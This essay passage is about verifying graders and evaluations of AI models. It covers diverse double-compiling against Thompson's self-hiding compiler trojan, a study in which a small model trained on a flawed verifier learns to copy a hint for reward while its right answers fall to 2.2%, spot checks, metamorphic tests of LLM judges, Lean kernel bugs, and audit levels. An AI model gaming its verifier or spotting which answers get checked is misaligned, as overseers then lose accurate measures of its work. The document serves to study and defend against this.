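An unverified check can still add a lot of support if it fails on different answers from the grader. Suppose a tester adds a second, unverified grader that also accepts 20% of wrong replies but errs independently of the medical grader. Of the 120 wrong replies that the medical grader accepts, only 24 get past both. The tester doesn't need proof that either grader is reliable, but does need a reason to think that they err differently. For panels of language models, there is often no such reason.

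A check can also help because it is simpler than the work it checks. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes many attempts, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. It doesn't matter whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

Every chain of checks ends in something people accept without checking. The practical aim is to end the chain at something easy to inspect, and to tell readers what that is.

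### A compiler that hides its own changes

Programmers met a severe form of this problem decades ago. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into binary code, which computers run. The C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used each version to build the next. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how to exploit this by adding two hidden rules to the compiler. One detected the Unix login program and made it accept a password that Thompson knew. The other detected the compiler's own source code and put both rules into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the rules from the source so that nobody reading it would find anything wrong, and every compiler built with the altered one would still contain them.

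Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." If there were no way around this, an outsider could read every line of a developer's evaluation harness and still not know what it did when it ran.

Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect the trick in 1998, and Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out in detail. It requires a second compiler, preferably by an unrelated team:

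1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, though its binary code will look different.
2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new binary with the suspect one, bit by bit.

If the source code describes the suspect compiler accurately, the two binaries are identical. The suspect compiler never runs during these steps, so it can't interfere. A mismatch means either that the suspect compiler contains something the source doesn't show or that a condition of the test wasn't met. For example, the two compilers must interpret the language the same way, and the same input must always produce the same output.

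The second compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. It can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't tamper with this compilation in the same way. To avoid detection, an attacker would need to have altered both compilers. Testers can make that harder by choosing a compiler older than the suspect one, running it on a different type of computer, or making harmless changes to the source code first.

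Wheeler tried the method on the Tiny C Compiler, using the widely used compiler gcc as the second compiler. The binaries did not match at first, and Wheeler traced the difference to two ordinary bugs, one in the handling of some negative numbers and one that left two unused bytes unset. After he fixed both, the binaries were identical. The check found accidental bugs, but there was probably no attack for it to find, because Wheeler had built the compiler under test and had good reason to think it was clean.

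A match shows only that the source and the binary correspond. The source can still contain errors or malicious code, but people can now find them by reading it. Wheeler compares a match to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, because repeating the test with a different compiler strengthens the evidence without making it conclusive.

Only part of this carries over to graders. Two correct compilations must agree on every bit, so a single difference is a warning, whereas competent LLM judges will disagree about many answers. Their disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong.

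### What a verifier's verdicts can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that studying a grader's records closely is not guaranteed to make a second grader unnecessary. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model trains on a verifier's pass or fail verdicts.

In this setup, each answer is either right or wrong, and the verifier accepts every right answer, so its only mistakes are wrong answers it accepts. A monitor is any procedure that looks for these mistakes. It can use the whole training record, including every question, answer and verdict, the model's weights, and the size and direction of every update. The record contains no other information about which answers are right.

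Suppose a training task asks for a program that returns the middle value of a list, and the tests use only lists of odd length. Two programs pass. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, program A returns 2, the lower of the two middle values, and program B returns 2.5, their average. Which program is right depends on what the person who set the task wanted:

| What the person wanted | Program A | Program B |
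|---|---|---|
| The lower middle value | Right | Accepted error |
| The average of the two | Accepted error | Right |
| Either | Right | Right |

The training record is the same in all three cases. Both programs pass, both earn a reward of 1, and the model's weights change in the same way. Moya and colleagues draw three conclusions from this kind of example:

- **Detection (Proposition 4.1).** No monitor can tell a world with accepted errors from one without. If a monitor raises the alarm 30% of the time when one of the programs is wrong, it also raises the alarm 30% of the time when both are right.
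- **Identification (Proposition 4.2).** Knowing that errors exist doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. A monitor that blames program B is correct if the person wanted the lower value and mistaken if they wanted the average. For any monitor and any accepted answer, there is a possible world that fits the record in which the monitor mislabels that answer at least half the time.
- **Correction (Proposition 4.3).** No adjustment to training that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer right answers. Making program B rarer removes errors in one world and right answers in the other.

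The proof compares two training runs step by step. Both start from the same model and use the same random choices, so they get the same first question and produce the same answer. The verifier returns the same verdict, so the model changes in the same way in both runs, and every later step matches for the same reason. The changes never depend on whether the answers are correct. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't change this, and neither does penalising the model for moving far from its starting point, which limits how much the model changes but doesn't ensure that it improves.

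In simulations of a simple learner, the reward rose even as the rate of right answers fell, which a developer tracking only the reward could miss. This happened when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When only 10% were wrong, the rate of right answers rose along with the reward.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds in every possible world, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. A programmer knows that people usually define the median of an even-length list as the average of the two middle values, and can conclude that program B is probably right. This knowledge doesn't come from the verdicts. An LLM judge that reads the programs may have the same knowledge, but relying on the judge means assuming that it is accurate. Likewise, researchers could use the exposure calculation to predict which trick a model would exploit only because they already knew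 which answers were tricks.

### Spot checks as a remedy

In a spot check, someone finds the true labels of a sample of graded answers independently of the grader. Moya and colleagues call this an audit. In the example, asking the person who set the task what the program should return for 1, 2, 3, 4 rules out at least one of the three worlds.

The paper also proposes using audits during training. After each batch, the method adjusts the model to make the audited errors less likely, but removes any part of the adjustment that would change how fast the acceptance rate is growing. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so if the adjustment doesn't change total acceptance, any drop in accepted wrong answers is matched by an equal rise in accepted right ones.

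The test used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward.

| Training method | Right answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
| Verifier, with every accepted answer audited | 97.2% |
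| Verifier, with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |

The verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers from the model trained without audits, so the model's performance would have looked nearly perfect to a developer who relied on the verifier.

Auditing repaired this task easily because one kind of error accounted for most of the problem and the audit labels were always correct. A sample would catch rare or varied errors less often, and audits that miss some errors can push training in the wrong direction. Auditing could also be expensive. In a run with a million accepted answers, auditing a quarter of them requires 250,000 true labels, which is feasible if better software tests supply them but not if doctors do.

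### How many spot checks are enough

Checking a finished evaluation takes far fewer labels than correcting a model throughout training. If a share p of the accepted answers are wrong, the chance that n random checks miss all the wrong ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2%, 149 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 4.9%.

| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
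|---|---|
| 24% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of answers that need rechecking is roughly 3 divided by the error rate, and it hardly depends on the total number of answers. In the medical case (top row), 120 of the 500 accepted replies are wrong, so a doctor who reread 11 of the 500 at random would probably find at least one that the grader wrongly accepted.

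Discovering a problem takes fewer checks than measuring it. If a tester checks 149 answers and finds 3 errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 6%. If the tester finds none, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. Spot checks also miss most errors. If 10,000 accepted answers include 200 errors, 149 checks will find about 3 of them. Those 3 may reveal a pattern that the tester can search for in the rest, and the tester can also use the labels from the checks to correct the score statistically.

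The arithmetic holds only for a random sample. If the developer picks the answers, or the model can tell which ones people will check, the result is weak evidence about the others. A tester who suspects where the errors are can find one with fewer checks than a random sample would need. Suppose 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, and all of the wrong ones are about drug doses, which make up 5% of the accepted answers. Then 40% of the dose answers are wrong, and 6 random checks among them give the same 95% chance of finding at least one error as 149 checks among all the answers.

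The checker also has to make fewer mistakes than the grader. If a doctor wrongly rejects 2% of right answers, 149 checks will produce about 3 false alarms, as many as the real errors. A second doctor can review the answers the first one rejected with little extra work, since there are only about 6. Checking accepted answers can't show which right answers the grader rejected, so a full check also needs a sample of the grader's rejections.

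### Planted answers and judge benchmarks

A tester can plant answers with known labels among the real ones instead of finding true labels for the real ones. In the medical case, the tester could take 100 correct replies, multiply a drug dose by ten in each, and mix them in with the rest. If the grader accepts 20 of the 100, its false-positive rate for errors of that kind is about 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 29%. A doctor doesn't have to grade the replies but should confirm that each change makes the reply wrong.

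A judge benchmark is a fixed set of examples that testers can reuse to check graders. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) cites one called FBI. To build it, researchers designed 22 kinds of damage to an answer, had a model produce 2,400 examples, and checked every one by hand. Other benchmarks use real outputs with human labels. FaithBench, for instance, contains summaries that people have labeled as faithful or unfaithful to their source.

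Graders can score poorly on such benchmarks. Before running their own experiments, Ludwick and Hsiao compared five judges with human labels. On FaithBench, their faithfulness judge would rate a random faithful summary above a random unfaithful one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For fluency, the rank correlation between judge and expert ratings was only 0.33.

Both methods check how the grader treats the answers in the test set, and rely on those answers resembling the ones it will grade in use. That is a strong assumption, because judges' accuracy on planted errors can depend heavily on which model wrote them. A public benchmark also relies on its labels being absent from the judge's training data, and a planted answer is less useful if the grader can recognise it as a plant.

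### Metamorphic tests

In a metamorphic test, the tester changes an answer in a controlled way and checks whether the grader's score responds as it should, without needing to know the correct score. For example, adding a claim that a specialist approved a medical reply should not affect the grader's verdict, but replacing the reply's correct diagnosis with a wrong one should change the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect".

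How a change should affect a score depends on what the judge measures. Extra relevant detail should lower a score for concision and raise one for coverage, so a fixed library of tests won't suit every judge. Ludwick and Hsiao built SANE to write tests for each judge separately. An AI agent (Claude Opus 5 in their study) reads the judge's instructions, code and sample inputs. It lists the abilities the judge should have, then writes recipes that each state a change to make and its expected effect on the score.

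In one example, the agent started from a neutral text about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a sentence that belittled a local association without swearing. A toxicity judge should not give the longer text a lower toxicity score, beyond a small allowance for noise. A judge that gave every text the same score would pass this test, so a useful set of tests must also include changes that should move the score.

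The tests can be wrong, so SANE screens them with three votes from GPT-5.2. The votes are on whether the recipe suits the judge, whether the new text makes the intended change, and whether the expected effect applies to it. A recipe is validated if at least 6 of its 10 examples pass. Ludwick and Hsiao compared the results with those of the Judge Reliability Harness, an earlier tool with a fixed library, across five kinds of judge.

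| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of recipe and judge proposed | 133 | 35 |
| Validated | 77 (58%) | 21 (60%) |
| Revealed at least one fault in a judge | 31 | 10 |
| Rank correlation with human-labelled results, 11 faithfulness judges | 0.85 | 0.10 |

SANE's proposals were no more likely to be valid than the older tool's, so its advantage in numbers came from making more of them. It found faults in all five judges, while the older tool found none in the judges of toxicity and professionalism. For coherence, however, three of the older tool's four validated recipes exposed faults, compared with four of SANE's eleven. A single failed example counted as a fault, and each judge ran only once per input, so random variation may explain some of the faults.

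The last row is the best evidence that the tests measure something real. Across 11 judges, those that passed more of SANE's tests tended to agree better with the human labels in FaithBench, which neither Opus 5 nor GPT-5.2 produced. That evidence covers only faithfulness. For the other four criteria, SANE relies on GPT-5.2 to check the tests that Opus 5 wrote, and no human checked a sample of them.

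Metamorphic tests check whether a judge responds sensibly to changes, but a judge can do that and still be wrong about the original answer. If the medical grader is wrong about a drug, it may make the same mistake however the reply is worded, and so pass every test of wording.

### Formal proof checkers

Mathematics and some software allow a much stronger check. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows by the rules. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. This is the multiplication example on a larger scale. A model may search for a proof in ways nobody understands, but the kernel examines only the finished proof, and anyone can read the kernel's code and run it again.

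People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. A kernel will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, which is true because no such prime exists. If a customer wants proof that a program never loses data, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means this and doesn't depend on conditions that will never hold when the program runs.

Users also trust the kernel, and two bugs in July 2026 show how much that trust involves. On July 22, Lean fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had easier ways to cheat. The bug did not affect the recommended method for checking possibly dishonest proofs, which uses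 a tool called comparator.

Six days later, Lean (2026) fixed a more serious bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that did get past comparator. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. According to a *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

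The independent check worked as Wheeler's argument predicts. An attacker needed two different bugs in two programs, and fixing either one was enough to stop the attack. A third checker, Lean4Lean, offered less protection because it had copied the relevant part of the official kernel's design and so had the same bug. In its slides, Lean (2026) lists at least four kernels and invites anyone to submit another, since disagreements between kernels expose bugs.

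Running a second check is practical. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that its checker takes 20% to 50% longer than the official one and can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. If the official checker takes 10 hours, the second check adds another 12 to 15.

These bugs are no reason to doubt ordinary proofs, because exploiting them took a program or proof built to do so. They matter more when a model trains against a proof checker, since training reinforces whatever the checker accepts. A developer who trains a model this way should run at least two unrelated kernels and keep both up to date. Formal proof can't check the medical score, because nobody can write "a competent doctor would accept this reply" as a mathematical statement.

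### Proof that a stated evaluation was run

Hardware attestation can check which software and model were used. A processor uses a secret key built into the chip to sign a record of the software it has loaded. The record contains a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An outsider who knows the hashes of the harness, the grader and the model's weights can confirm that this combination ran, without seeing the weights. The outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the secrecy of the key and the design of the hardware. Thompson warned that tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels of a machine, and Wheeler noted that there is no easy way to compare two chips as one compares files bit by bit.

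A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a statement is true, without revealing anything else. The developer could first publish a commitment to the model, a code that ties it to one exact set of weights without disclosing them. It could then prove that the model with those weights scored 50% on the 1,000 medical questions under the published grader. Readers would have to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, instead of the chip and the developer's staff. They would also have to confirm that the proved statement describes the evaluation they care about. Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

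Both techniques could show whether the software recorded what happened. They could also show whether the tested model is the released one, if the company proved that customers get the same weights. Neither can show that the grader is accurate. Even if the developer proved that the medical grader accepted 500 of the 1,000 replies, the true score would still be 40%. A developer could also run 27 variants and publish a proof only for the best one. To rule that out, it would have to commit to a single variant before the test or provide a tamper-evident log of every run.

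### Documentation and levels of assurance

Documentation is much easier to adopt. The LLJ Cards divide 45 questions among five cards, on the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial phase, the final pipeline, and the evaluation of the judge itself. Several questions correspond to the checks above. They cover whether the evaluators tested the judge for validity and reliability, whether the test set included hard cases, and when the evaluators stopped adjusting the prompt, since further adjustment can change the score.

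Chehbouni and colleagues point out that evaluators usually validate a judge by correlating its scores with one reference measure, which captures only part of what makes an evaluation valid. The cards therefore also cover the harm that wrong results could cause and any plans to maintain or retire the system. Filling in a card does not verify the answers, but it puts any false ones on record.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. The levels describe how much evidence the auditor gathered and how far it relied on the company's word, whereas AEF-1 concerns whether the evaluator is independent.

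| Level | Length and rough cost | What it could detect | What auditors still assume | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards | The company's statements are true | Now |
| AAL-2 | Several months, $1 million or more | Negligence, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
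| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Nobody has an unknown way around the checks or the cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

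The estimates are from January 2026. Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the last two dates depended on large investments starting soon. Hardware attestation appears only at AAL-4, which they considered infeasible at the time. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would probably get more work if audits became standard.

The column of remaining assumptions is the most useful part of the scheme because it shows readers where the checks end. An AAL-1 audit of the medical test would probably miss the 27 variants if the company didn't mention them. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's internal tests and look for selective reporting. They also use statistical signatures, an easier substitute for attestation, to confirm that the tested model matches the one customers get.

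At AAL-4, several audit teams with no shared dependencies work separately, and testers attack the verification tools themselves. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accounting firms of American public companies. Its job would be simpler than the auditors' own, which partly answers the sceptic's question of who checks it. It could repeat a random sample of the auditors' findings, as the technicians in Gujarat did with pollution readings, without repeating every audit.

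Spot checks are a better way than an expensive audit to find out whether a grader is too lenient. At five minutes each, 149 checks would take a doctor about twelve and a half hours. An audit is worth the expense for questions that no sample of answers can settle, such as how many models the developer tested before choosing one to announce.
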